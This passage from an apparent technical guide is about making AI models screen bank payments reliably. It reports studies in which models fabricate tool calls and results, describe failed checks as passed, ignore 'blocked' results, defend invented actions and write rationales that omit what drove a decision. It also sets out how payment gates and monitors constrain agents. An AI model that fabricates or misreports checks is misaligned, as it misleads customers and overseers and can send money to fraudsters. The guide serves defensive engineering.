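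Later tests apply the same idea to reasoning models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints include a supposed earlier answer and an answer key hidden in a question's metadata, and software searches the reasoning for phrases that acknowledge them. The bank could run a similar test by adding "already approved by the finance director" to a set of suspicious invoices and counting how many decisions change from "review" to "pay". If decisions change and the rationales don't mention the approval, the rationales are leaving out something that affected the decisions.

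Another kind of test replaces the model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) gave GPT-4 random reasoning in place of its own. Its accuracy on multiplication fell from 86% to 4%, so those answers depended on the written steps. On addition it fell by less than one percentage point, because GPT-4 could add the numbers regardless of the written steps.

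*Correlation or Causation* (2025) used such interventions to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before they answer. In the ideal pattern, the answer follows from the written reasoning, and irrelevant changes to the instructions don't affect the answer. The ordinary models showed this pattern in 30% of cases and the reasoning models in 63%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training rewarded answers that a program could check, showed it almost always.

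So a current model's thinking is a better guide to its decision than an older model's was. But that result doesn't cover the bank's rationale field, which the model writes after thinking. A model that thinks first may have decided on "review" before it starts writing the call. The rationale then comes after the real decision, even in version A, where the rationale field comes before the decision field. Field order can't fix this, because the application doesn't control what happens in the thinking and receives at most a summary of it.

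Explanations written after an answer are less informative than step-by-step reasoning. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama 3's answers, step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 17.9 percentage points, while explanations written afterwards helped only a little. This may be partly because step-by-step reasoning tends to lead visibly to the answer, which makes the answer easy to predict whether or not the reasoning reflects how the model reached it.

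Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision, sometimes for the worse. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between risky options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or full mathematical reasoning. Conversational models' choices varied with the request, and were often less rational with a longer explanation than with a short one. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, hardly changed their choices. A bank that adds a rationale field only for its records should therefore check whether the assistant still makes the same decisions.

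A good reply to the doubts about faithfulness is that they matter least on hard tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on those steps, and reading them shows how the model reached it. GPT-4's multiplication is a clear example. A model could decide on a simple payment for one reason and write down another, but it would struggle to reconcile forty invoice lines while writing about something else.

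I'd put the point more narrowly, though, because what counts is whether the model needs the written steps, and difficulty alone doesn't settle that.

Written reasoning made almost no difference on a set of hard logic questions. GPT-4 got 69% of them right, and random reasoning lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Noticing a new account number and a short deadline takes very few steps, so the bank's rationale is probably closer to the addition case than to the multiplication case.

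### What current interfaces allow

Anthropic warns that Claude may refuse a request, with the category `reasoning_extraction`, if a tool field such as a rationale asks it to write out its thinking step by step. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other Claude models may also refuse, under the same category, requests to include their internal reasoning in the visible response.

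Some of the designs with the best results include features that resemble what Anthropic advises against: a field called `think`, a tool that takes a `thought`, and a description that tells the model to derive its values step by step. A developer who copies one of them from a paper should test it on the current model first. The application also has to treat a refusal as a missing assessment and hold the payment.

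Developers can't reliably make a model reason either. *Reasoning*, a page in the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, describes GPT-5.6's effort setting as an upper limit. Even at a high setting, the model may generate no reasoning tokens on a prompt it rates as easy. A routine-looking invoice from a known supplier could well be such a prompt, and a fraudster would try to write that kind of invoice.

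GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, according to the same page, and reject requests to turn reasoning off. Their reasoning may still not concern the account number. Some providers report how many reasoning tokens a response used, so an application can at least detect responses that used none.

Anthropic's interface also disables thinking for a request, without returning an error, if an application changes the thinking setting between a tool call and its result. With thinking off, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the request also asks for JSON output. If a developer turns thinking off to save money and relies on a rationale field instead, the model could therefore skip the check entirely.

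### What a rationale field is good for

A rationale field is most useful when the model has nowhere else to reason. Examples include older and smaller models without thinking, and models such as Opus 5 when a forced tool call skips thinking. The field should come before the decision, and the schema should be small. If the model accepts only automatic tool choice, or the task is difficult, the application can send two requests instead. The first forbids tools and has the model write its assessment as ordinary text, and the second has it record the decision. The bank can then also test whether the assessment affects the decision by substituting the assessment of a different invoice.

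On a model that already thinks, the field is more useful for collecting evidence that someone can check. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a strict version of this for models that grade texts. The model first writes short notes with quotations from the source, the system locks the notes, and the model then has to score the texts from the notes alone. A simpler version for the bank would be:

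```json
"properties": {
  "evidence": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "Copy the words from the invoice that bear most on whether to pay it."
  },
  "explanation": {
    "type": "string",
    "description": "One sentence for the person who reviews this payment."
  },
  "verdict": {"type": "string", "enum": ["pay", "review", "cannot_tell"]}
}
```

The field names are in alphabetical order, so the verdict comes last even if an interface sorts them. The descriptions call for evidence and a short explanation, as Anthropic advises. They must also match the system prompt. When Lin put wrong definitions in the schema and the right ones in the system prompt, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 73%.

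The application can search the invoice for the quoted words and reject the call if they aren't there. This catches an invented quotation, but not a real one that the model picked to justify a decision it had already made. A reviewer can use the explanation to decide which payments to look at first, such as one where the call quotes "please use our new account" and still returns "pay".

The bank shouldn't rely on the rationale field to decide whether to release a payment. A model can easily write a fluent rationale for either verdict, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of them may start to approve payments because the rationales sound reasonable. Once the bank knows which facts a good rationale should mention, it can often have code check them directly. For example, the application has Halden Marine's old account number on file, so it can hold any payment to a new one, whatever the model writes.

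## Fabricated, failed and ignored check results

After the application has run a screening, the model still has to report the result and act on it. The customer sees only what the model writes, and the bank's money moves when the model generates `send_payment`. In each of these four runs, one of those steps goes wrong:

```
never called   message  "Halden Marine has passed screening."

invented       call     screen_payee("Halden Marine", 18400)
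               result   "clear"
               message  "Halden Marine is clear, and the new account is theirs."

failed         call     screen_payee("Halden Marine", 18400)
               result   {"status": "ok", "data": null}
               message  "Halden Marine has passed screening."

ignored        call     screen_payee("Halden Marine", 18400)
               result   "blocked"
               call     send_payment("Halden Marine", 18400)
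               result   "sent"
```

In the "never called" run, the model tells the customer about a screening that did not happen. In the "invented" run, the screening did happen, but it did not include an account number check, so that part of the message comes from the model alone. In the "failed" run, the model supplied a verdict that the tool had not returned. The "ignored" run contains no false statement, and it produced no error because the payment tool accepted the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* notes that in such cases the assistant may confidently report that the task is complete.

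Forcing the screening call prevents only the "never called" run.

### Reports of checks that never ran

Chat assistants pretended to do things before they had the tools to do them. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on a site where the models could not access the web or run code. In 450 programming conversations, the user's request assumed an ability that the assistant lacked, such as opening a link. The assistant refused outright in only a minority of them, and in some of the others it pretended to comply.

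Fabrication continued in models trained to use tools. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" (quoted in O'Brien et al.) and produces long justifications when users question the fabrications.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often this happens in 13 models, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A run counted as fabricated if no tool had returned anything and the answer still asserted a result or action that depended on one. The rates ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Here are eight of the models:

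| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 (8B) | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 0% |

These figures are lower bounds because they come from a fixed set of rules that missed about a third of the cases a language-model judge flagged. The judge flagged fabrication in 65.5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's runs.

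Much of the problem came from the software that ran the models. It told each model to write an action as a line of text, wait for the result, and eventually write a final answer, rather than using the providers' tool-calling interfaces. But nothing stopped the model from generating more text after the action, and if a response contained both an action and a final answer, the software took the answer and ended the run. The proprietary models had 469 runs without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together. It had requested the tool and then written the result it expected, and the run ended before the software executed anything. In the bank's case, the assistant would request the screening and then say that Halden Marine was clear without waiting for the result.

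With native function calling, the model's own structured format for calls, Qwen2.5-14B made a call in 93.5% of runs, compared with 61% in the text-based setup. At most 6.5% of runs could therefore contain an answer with no call behind it. That upper bound is well below the 17% of runs in which the same model fabricated results in the text-based setup. A developer who parses calls out of plain text should therefore stop generation at the end of each action and reject any answer that arrives in the same response as the action.

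Gurram also gave four OpenAI models 80 tasks each with simulated tools and again with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones, so simulating the tools doesn't seem to have caused the fabrication.

A fabricated answer is hard to recognise without the trace. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram matched words in its answers against reference texts, but 5.6% when a program compared the same runs with the correct calls and results. Three people labelled 100 runs with only task descriptions to compare against, and they accepted eight answers that described plausible results although no tool had run. Two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid calls, so Soni left them out of the main *ToolFailBench* results. Several of their answers still cited a tool by name and gave plausible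 values.

Models don't reliably stop when a required tool is missing, either. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions required a call to a verification tool before a request for disaster-relief supplies, but the researchers had removed the tool, so the right response was to stop. In one run, the model called nothing and made up the results. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent appeared to complete a task that was impossible without the missing tools. In 91 of them, the agent had answered without calling any required tool. The models may have memorised some of those answers, since the tasks came from public datasets. A model can't have memorised whether a bank's new supplier is on its fraud list, but it could still confidently report "passed" if a configuration error dropped the screening tool from the request.

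Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model lists unauthorised transactions and circumvented controls as examples of such actions. The result is encouraging for how the model uses a payment tool, but it doesn't measure how often the model's account of a screening is true.

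### Failed checks that models report as successful

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* forces the model to call a tool, so it tests only what the model does after the call. Each of its 1,024 items asks for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as the balance of a particular account. The model must call the tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two and then has to answer. Every call within an item returns the same unusable payload, so retrying can't help. The items cover 16 domains and eight types of failure in equal numbers.

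A response counts as dishonest if it asserts a value that the payload can't support, repeats a corrupted value as the answer, or declines for an invented reason, such as not being allowed to see account balances. The main analysis uses 688 items. It leaves out the other 336, where the question falls outside the tool's stated purpose and the tool's limits are a true reason to decline.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model, gave dishonest responses on 14.10% of the 688 items under an ordinary prompt that told it to base its answer on the tool's result. Nearly all of these were fabrications, not false excuses. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

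| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

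The model never misreported a failure that the tool had labelled as a failure. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the model often didn't infer that the call had failed.

For a screening tool, the 8.1% for empty results may be the most worrying figure in the table. An account balance can't be empty, but an empty result from a fraud-list search normally means the payee is clean. It could also mean the search ran against an empty table. The bank's tool should return the word "clear" only after a completed search, and its code should turn anything else it doesn't recognise into an explicit error before the model sees it. The study lists this conversion as future work and doesn't test it, but the last two rows suggest it would help a lot.

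The prompt also affected the dishonest rate. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's result, the rate was 10.17%. With the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, it was 24.67%, though the CrewAI test replayed a single turn instead of running the live loop. The researchers read the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

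The most effective remedy was a short addition to the prompt that required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on a line before its answer, and listed the cases that count as failed. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. Two prompts that told the model to check the result, but gave it no status to report instead of an answer, lowered the rate only to 4.51% and 6.54%.

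The application can also read this line. When the model wrote "FAILED", its answer was honest more than 99.6% of the time, and when it omitted the line, nearly half of its answers were fabricated. A bank could hold any payment where the status is missing or "FAILED", but it shouldn't treat "OK" as proof, since the model writes that too.

The remedy had a large effect, but the evidence for it is narrow. The researchers tested it with three frameworks' prompts as well as their own, and it lowered the fabrication rate each time, though only to between 3.56% and 6.09%. They didn't test it on other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, they compared only the simpler prompts. Fabrication was 17.5, 6.2 and 15.3 percentage points higher, respectively, with the ordinary prompt than with the neutral one, and an instruction to verify the result lowered it in all three models,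 significantly in two. Every item had an unusable payload, so the study didn't measure how often the status line would lead a model to reject a good result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as the main model, did the labelling, and one person checked a sample of 30 labels.

A clear error message may also help less in a longer task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and planned a tool failure in each of 2,100 runs. In 17.3% of the runs, the agent ended by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%. Even when the system plainly denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended this way. This rate probably differs from the 0% because these agents had other tools, so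 an agent that couldn't open one file could build a wrong answer from another source.

Agents fabricated most often after receiving partial data, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. To check that the content of the result was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail in three ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a denial. The equivalent for the bank is a fraud list that loaded only as far as the letter G, so a search for Halden Marine finds nothing and looks just like a pass.

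Writing out their reasoning helped the agents notice such problems. Without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. This is another reason to return to automatic tool choice after a forced call returns its result. An instruction never to invent values lowered the rate to 13.7%, but it didn't help when the data was partial, presumably because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed.

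Checking the answers afterwards had a similar gap. Kaynar and colleagues wrote code that compares the values in an answer with the tool outputs and recalculates simple totals. Combined with a stronger model monitoring the run, this code cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the code alone didn't help with partial data, because if the agent receives only half the rows, the total of that half still matches the tool output. The tool has to indicate whether its data is complete, for example by returning both the number of records it searched and the number expected.

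An agent can also receive an error or a timeout for an action that succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies this case. If `send_payment` times out after the bank has sent the money, a model that retries pays Halden Marine twice. The paper proposes a wrapper around the tool that checks whether the action has already happened before allowing a retry.

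### Correct results that models ignore

A model can also receive a good result and not use it. Soni's benchmark was designed to provoke this with tools that return values contradicting what a model might remember, such as an unexpected share price. On the 750 questions that needed a tool, models called it but left the returned data out of their answers between 0.67% (two Qwen models) and 30.43% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the time. The rate was 4.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.48% for GPT-5.4-mini. Finance was the worst of the five fields, perhaps because models have strong priors about prices. Models invented details, as in the made-up account confirmation, less often, on 0.13% to 2.42% of the questions.

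Soni measured what models wrote, but the bank also cares about what they do. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured actions, although it tested stored memories and not tool results. In 55 episodes, the agent's memory system retrieved the correct, most recent value and added it to the model's context. The agent acted on that value in only 30 of them, so having the right information in context is evidently not enough to make a model use it.

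Neither result is a good estimate of how often a current model would pay after a check returns "blocked". A model may remember a different share price from the one a tool returns, but it has no memory of Halden Marine's screening status. The frontier models that Zhao and Lin tested on authorisation took prohibited actions other than opening protected records in at most 2% of cases. An insistent customer is probably the greater risk, because the tool-calling interface doesn't make the model prioritise "blocked" over the customer's messages.

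### Wrong results that models trust

More often, models trust their tools too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered genuine tool results so that they contained a plausible error, then counted how often 14 models passed it on. They also looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool:

| Tool | Error in the final answer | Same, where the model knew the answer |
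|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model summarising documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II when given altered search results. Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the error in the search results about half the time. On the questions they could answer without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%.

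When Qwen3-235B with thinking gave a wrong answer based on the altered code output, its reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and the correct number in 64%. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an error from search or code results included a warning about it. A bank that reads only the assistant's final message would miss doubts that appeared only in the reasoning. Six of the models also accepted a wrong calculation far more often when it came from a tool (40.2%) than when the user supplied the same output (1.8%), though the two conditions differed in other ways.

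A check can return an accurate result about the wrong thing. In another experiment, Gurram took a model's correct first call and swapped one argument before execution, so that a question about London returned the weather in Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, 71.0% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the swap. It was rare for a model to notice the problem and call again. If a bug made the bank's application screen the wrong company, the assistant would probably not catch it, especially if the result was only the word "clear". It would be better to return the payee and amount with the verdict, so that code can compare them with the payment.

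Models may also treat an approval as covering more than was checked. One task in *AgentAbstain* contained records with physically impossible locations, and none of eleven models challenged them. Some called a verification tool that checked only the times, accepted its approval and reported full confidence.

Training or instructing a model to be more sceptical of tool results can also make it reject correct ones. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions where either the model or the tool was right. The models followed a correct tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases, but kept their own correct answer against a wrong tool in only 6.5% to 17.1%. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on examples of both kinds raised the rate at which it kept its own correct answer from 10.9% to 53.4%, but lowered the rate at which it followed a correct tool from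 86.0% to 57.9%. The trade-off was smaller with prompts. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the models passed on fewer errors (67.6%, down from 75.4%), but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. An instruction to investigate conflicts with further tool calls reduced errors less, to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy.

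For a payee check, the two mistakes aren't equally bad. The model has no information about the bank's records that the screening tool lacks, so it shouldn't overrule "blocked". But it may well have detected something on the invoice that the tool had no access to. The bank can therefore let the model send a "clear" payee for review, but not approve payment to a "blocked" one. Doubts about the tool's data are better handled by the people who maintain the fraud list, because the model can't discover through further reasoning that the list is a week old.

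### What logs, call identifiers and receipts prove

A model can write "Halden Marine has passed screening" whether or not a screening took place, so proof of the screening has to come from something the model can't write.

The weakest such evidence is the call identifier that the application returns with each result. It shows which call the result belongs to, but not that the application ran the screening, because a dummy function can return "clear" with a valid identifier. An identifier in the model's prose is evidence only once someone has looked it up.

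An application log is stronger evidence if the code that runs the screening also writes the log entry, and the model has no tool that can edit it. The entry then shows which function ran, with which arguments, when, and what it returned. If the screening was never called, the missing entry shows this immediately. But anyone who can edit the log can add an entry later, and if the screening function is a dummy, the entry only shows that the dummy ran.

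A signed receipt protects the entry against later changes. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system in which the software that executes a tool call also creates a receipt for it. The signature is an HMAC, a short code that a program computes from a message and a secret key:

```
signature = HMAC(key, receipt id | tool name | hash of the arguments
                      | hash of the output | time)
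```

A hash is a short value computed from some data, and it changes if the data changes. To check a receipt, the software recomputes the signature and compares it with the one on the receipt. The model receives the receipt's identifier and the tool's output but never the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a screening that didn't happen. If someone changes the stored output from "blocked" to "clear", the hash no longer matches.

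Basu's receipts also store a count of the results and some extracted facts, but the signature formula includes neither, even though Basu lists the count among the fields that the signature protects. Software that relies on those fields should recompute them from the signed output or add them to the signature. An HMAC uses the same key to sign and to check, so the bank can verify its own receipts, but an outside auditor has to trust that the bank didn't forge them. A public-key signature would solve that problem, because the auditor could check it without being able to create one.

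Software can use receipts to catch false statements only if it can match each statement to its receipt. Basu's system asks the model to label each claim with its source, and models complied in about 85% to 92% of responses. The software then compares the claims with the receipts. On 1,800 artificial scenarios, it caught 94.2% of the references to calls that never ran, 89.1% of the altered facts and 82.3% of the inferences that a model presented as tool output, with false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Looking up a receipt is an exact operation, so the misses probably come mostly from matching prose to receipts. Basu inserted the errors deliberately, and real ones may be subtler, such as a paraphrase that misleads without contradicting any stored field.

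Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, also point out that a valid source and a valid trace can still be attached to the wrong claim, action or run. Last month's receipt for Halden Marine, though genuine, is not evidence about today's invoice from Halden Marine Trading. The researchers propose tying each claim to the exact passage that supports it, the steps that led to it and the version of the source at the time. For the bank, the receipt would name the payee, account, amount and invoice, and the version of the fraud list that the tool searched.

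| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's statement | the model wrote it | whether any screening took place |
| Call identifier | this result answers this call | whether the application ran the real screening |
| Application log | which code ran, on what arguments, with what result | later edits, dummy functions, wrong data |
| Receipt signed by the application | the record hasn't changed since signing | dummy functions, wrong data, a stolen key |
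| Receipt signed by the screening service | the service itself returned this verdict | wrong data, a stolen key, use for another payment |

Only the method in the bottom row detects the dummy function a developer forgot to replace, because that function has no access to the screening service's key. A signature can't correct an out-of-date fraud list, though. Basu found that 98.7% of the claims in the "fully verified" category were correct, and that most of the incorrect ones repeated errors in the tool's output.

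Receipts also don't stop a payment. In the "ignored" run, valid receipts for the "blocked" screening result and the "sent" payment would only prove how the bank lost €18,400. To prevent the loss, the bank needs a gate that checks the screening result directly before the payment goes out.

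## Which rules about checks can be enforced outside the model

The application executes every payment, so its code can also refuse one, whatever the model has written. A refusal doesn't depend on the tool-choice setting, so it works equally well with the Claude models that don't support forced calls. It also comes at a better time than a forced call, because the model has already specified the payee and the amount.

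Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, with an untrusted program in place of the model. Their results show which rules outside code can and can't enforce.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

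For the bank, this means that the model has no tool that can edit the screening records or the gate's code, no payment can bypass the gate, and the gate is short. Anderson objected to treating one operating system of the time as a monitor because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Nobody can test a language model completely either, so a second model that reviews payments isn't a reference monitor, though it could be one of the checks the gate requires.

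Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made complete mediation a general design principle, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were sceptical of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also advised designers to define the conditions that permit access rather than those that forbid it. A payment gate follows this advice if it pays only when the check returns "clear", rather than refusing only when it returns "blocked".

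### Safety and liveness

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program that is about to break one. The monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in the current run. It can't wait for a later step to correct a violation, because the run might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

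Schneider proved that every rule such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, meaning a rule that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. If P(σ) means that the trace σ satisfies the rule, the definitions are:

```
safety     if P(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ' such that
           P(τ) is false for every trace τ that starts with σ'

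liveness   for every finite trace σ, there is a trace τ that starts with σ
           such that P(τ) is true
```

"No payment before a clear screening" is a safety property. Once a trace contains an unscreened payment, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. The monitor therefore has a definite moment to act, just before the payment.

"Every run includes a screening" is a liveness property. A screening could still happen as long as the run continues, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule has definitely been broken. Stopping the run would only ensure that the screening never happens.

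Schneider gives a similar example from online trade. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service. But it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller could still do nothing. Likewise, the bank's gate can ensure that no unscreened payee receives money, even if only by refusing every payment, but it can't ensure that Halden Marine gets paid.

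The bank can sometimes replace a liveness property with a safety property by adding a deadline. "No final answer before a screening" is a safety property, and the application can enforce it by withholding the model's message until a screening has run. A deadline in seconds is also a safety property, but Schneider points out that no monitor of this kind can enforce it, because time keeps passing after a program is stopped. For example, refusing calls wouldn't make every screening finish within ten seconds of the customer's request.

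### Inserting and suppressing actions

If the application withholds the answer and the model never calls the screening tool, the customer never gets a reply. The application can avoid this by making the call itself.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can do this, which they call edit automata. At each step, an edit automaton takes its current state and the action the program wants to perform next. It can insert an action of its own or suppress the program's action. Suppose the model requests a payment without a screening:

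```
model requests   send_payment("Halden Marine", 18400)
code inserts     screen_payee("Halden Marine", 18400)   result "clear"
code releases    send_payment("Halden Marine", 18400)   result "sent"
```

If the screening returns "blocked", the code suppresses the payment instead.

Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for a monitor. It is sound if every run it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it doesn't change the effect of runs that already obeyed the rule. A gate that refuses every payment is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks payments that obey the rule.

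An edit automaton can also suppress actions and release them later, which lets it enforce some liveness properties. For example, it can enforce a rule that any program that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program requests the audit, then releases them all. The rule "always screen" could be enforced the same way.

This method works only if the program reaches points where its actions so far satisfy the rule. Suppose the rule is that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. A program could obey it while always opening the next resource before closing the last. One resource would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding.

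The method also fails if an action has to reach the outside world before the program can continue. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to undo the sending. If the bank's application returned "sent" while still holding the payment, the model would tell the customer the money had gone.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these results to agents that call tools. One rule in the paper requires a confirmation to eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or refuse each payment immediately can't, because it could allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that would have been.

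*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that puts changes to stored data in a staging area. It delays effects on outside parties until it has validated them, because they can't be reversed once sent.

A monitor also can't insert certain actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key. The bank's code can run a screening but can't supply a customer's confirmation.

The gate can't enforce a rule that the model must consider the screening result carefully, either by refusing actions or by inserting them, because two runs can have identical traces even if the model weighed the result in one and ignored it in the other. A more precise rule might require that a different result would have led the model to a different action, but that compares the run with others that didn't take place. Schneider excludes rules about information flow for the same reason, because whether one value reveals another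 depends on the values in other possible runs. The bank can test the model in advance by changing the screening result and repeating the run, but the gate can't do this in the middle of a payment. It can only refuse to pay when the result is "blocked", whether or not the model considered it.

### A payment gate, step by step

A simple gate for the bank has two states. It starts in NOT CLEARED and follows these transitions:

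| State | Event | Next state | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT CLEARED | screening returns "clear" | CLEARED | |
| CLEARED | screening returns anything else | NOT CLEARED | |
| NOT CLEARED | model requests `send_payment` | NOT CLEARED | refused |
| CLEARED | model requests `send_payment` | CLEARED | executed |

Six runs show where this gate falls short:

| What the model does | Two-state gate | Condition the gate lacks |
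|---|---|---|
| Screens Halden Marine for €18,400 and pays it €18,400 | pays, correctly | none |
| Pays Halden Marine without a screening | refuses, correctly | none |
| Screens Halden Marine and pays Halden Marine Trading | pays | same payee |
| Screens Halden Marine on Monday and pays it on Friday | pays | recent screening |
| Screens a payment of €18,400 and pays €81,400 | pays | same amount |
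| Screens once and pays €18,400 twice | pays twice | unused screening |

The gate has to remember what the model screened, not just that a screening returned "clear". With thousands of payees and amounts, a diagram of all the possible states would be enormous. Schneider's solution is to store the state in variables and write each transition as a condition followed by an update. For the bank, the code that runs each screening can record the payee, amount, result and time. The payment function then consults that record:

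```python
def send_payment(payee, amount):
    with lock:
        r = screenings.latest(payee)
        if r is None:               return "refused: payee not screened"
        if r.result != "clear":     return "refused: screening not clear"
        if r.amount != amount:      return "refused: different amount screened"
        if now() - r.time > LIMIT:  return "refused: screening too old"
        if r.used:                  return "refused: screening already used"
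        r.used = True
    return bank.transfer(payee, amount)
```

This version makes the right decision in all six runs, provided that `LIMIT` is shorter than the gap between Monday and Friday. It looks up the payee's latest record, not just any "clear" one, because a supplier that passed this morning may have failed an hour ago. If a response contains both the screening and the payment, the gate refuses the payment unless the screening has already returned "clear".

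The time limit is a compromise. If the limit were ten minutes, the bank would still pay a supplier that it blocked five minutes after the screening. Saltzer and Schroeder identified this danger in remembered results. A shorter limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

The lock matters when the model requests the same payment twice in one response. Without it, both requests could find the record unused before either marked it as used. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for a monitor that checks agents' tool calls. A reviewer can approve an exact call for one use, and the monitor rejects the call if its arguments change. The proofs assume that the monitor handles one call at a time.

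Their monitor uses up the approval before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. In *Trident* (2026), only a successful payment uses up the permission. The stricter order is safer for a bank because it stops a model that retries after a timeout from paying twice on one screening. But a payment that really did fail then needs a new screening.

Each refusal includes a reason, so the model can correct the problem. American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes the same pattern in a workflow that verifies identity, validates the account, approves the transaction and executes the transfer. If an agent requests the transfer before the approval, the refusal includes the missing step. The agent can then complete that step, change its plan or pass the case to someone else. The company gives no figures on how often agents recover.

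### Four ways to tie the check to the payment

A gate that consults records is only one of several designs, and for a simple screening it isn't the easiest:

| Design | How it works | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs the check first | The application screens the open invoice and offers the payment only if the result is "clear" | Whether to pay |
| The action includes the check | `send_payment` screens the payee and then transfers the money | Whether to pay, whom and how much |
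| A gate consults records | The application refuses a payment that has no matching screening | The same, and when to screen |
| The action requires a token | The screening service issues a token, and the payment service won't pay without it | The same, when to screen and perhaps passing on the token |

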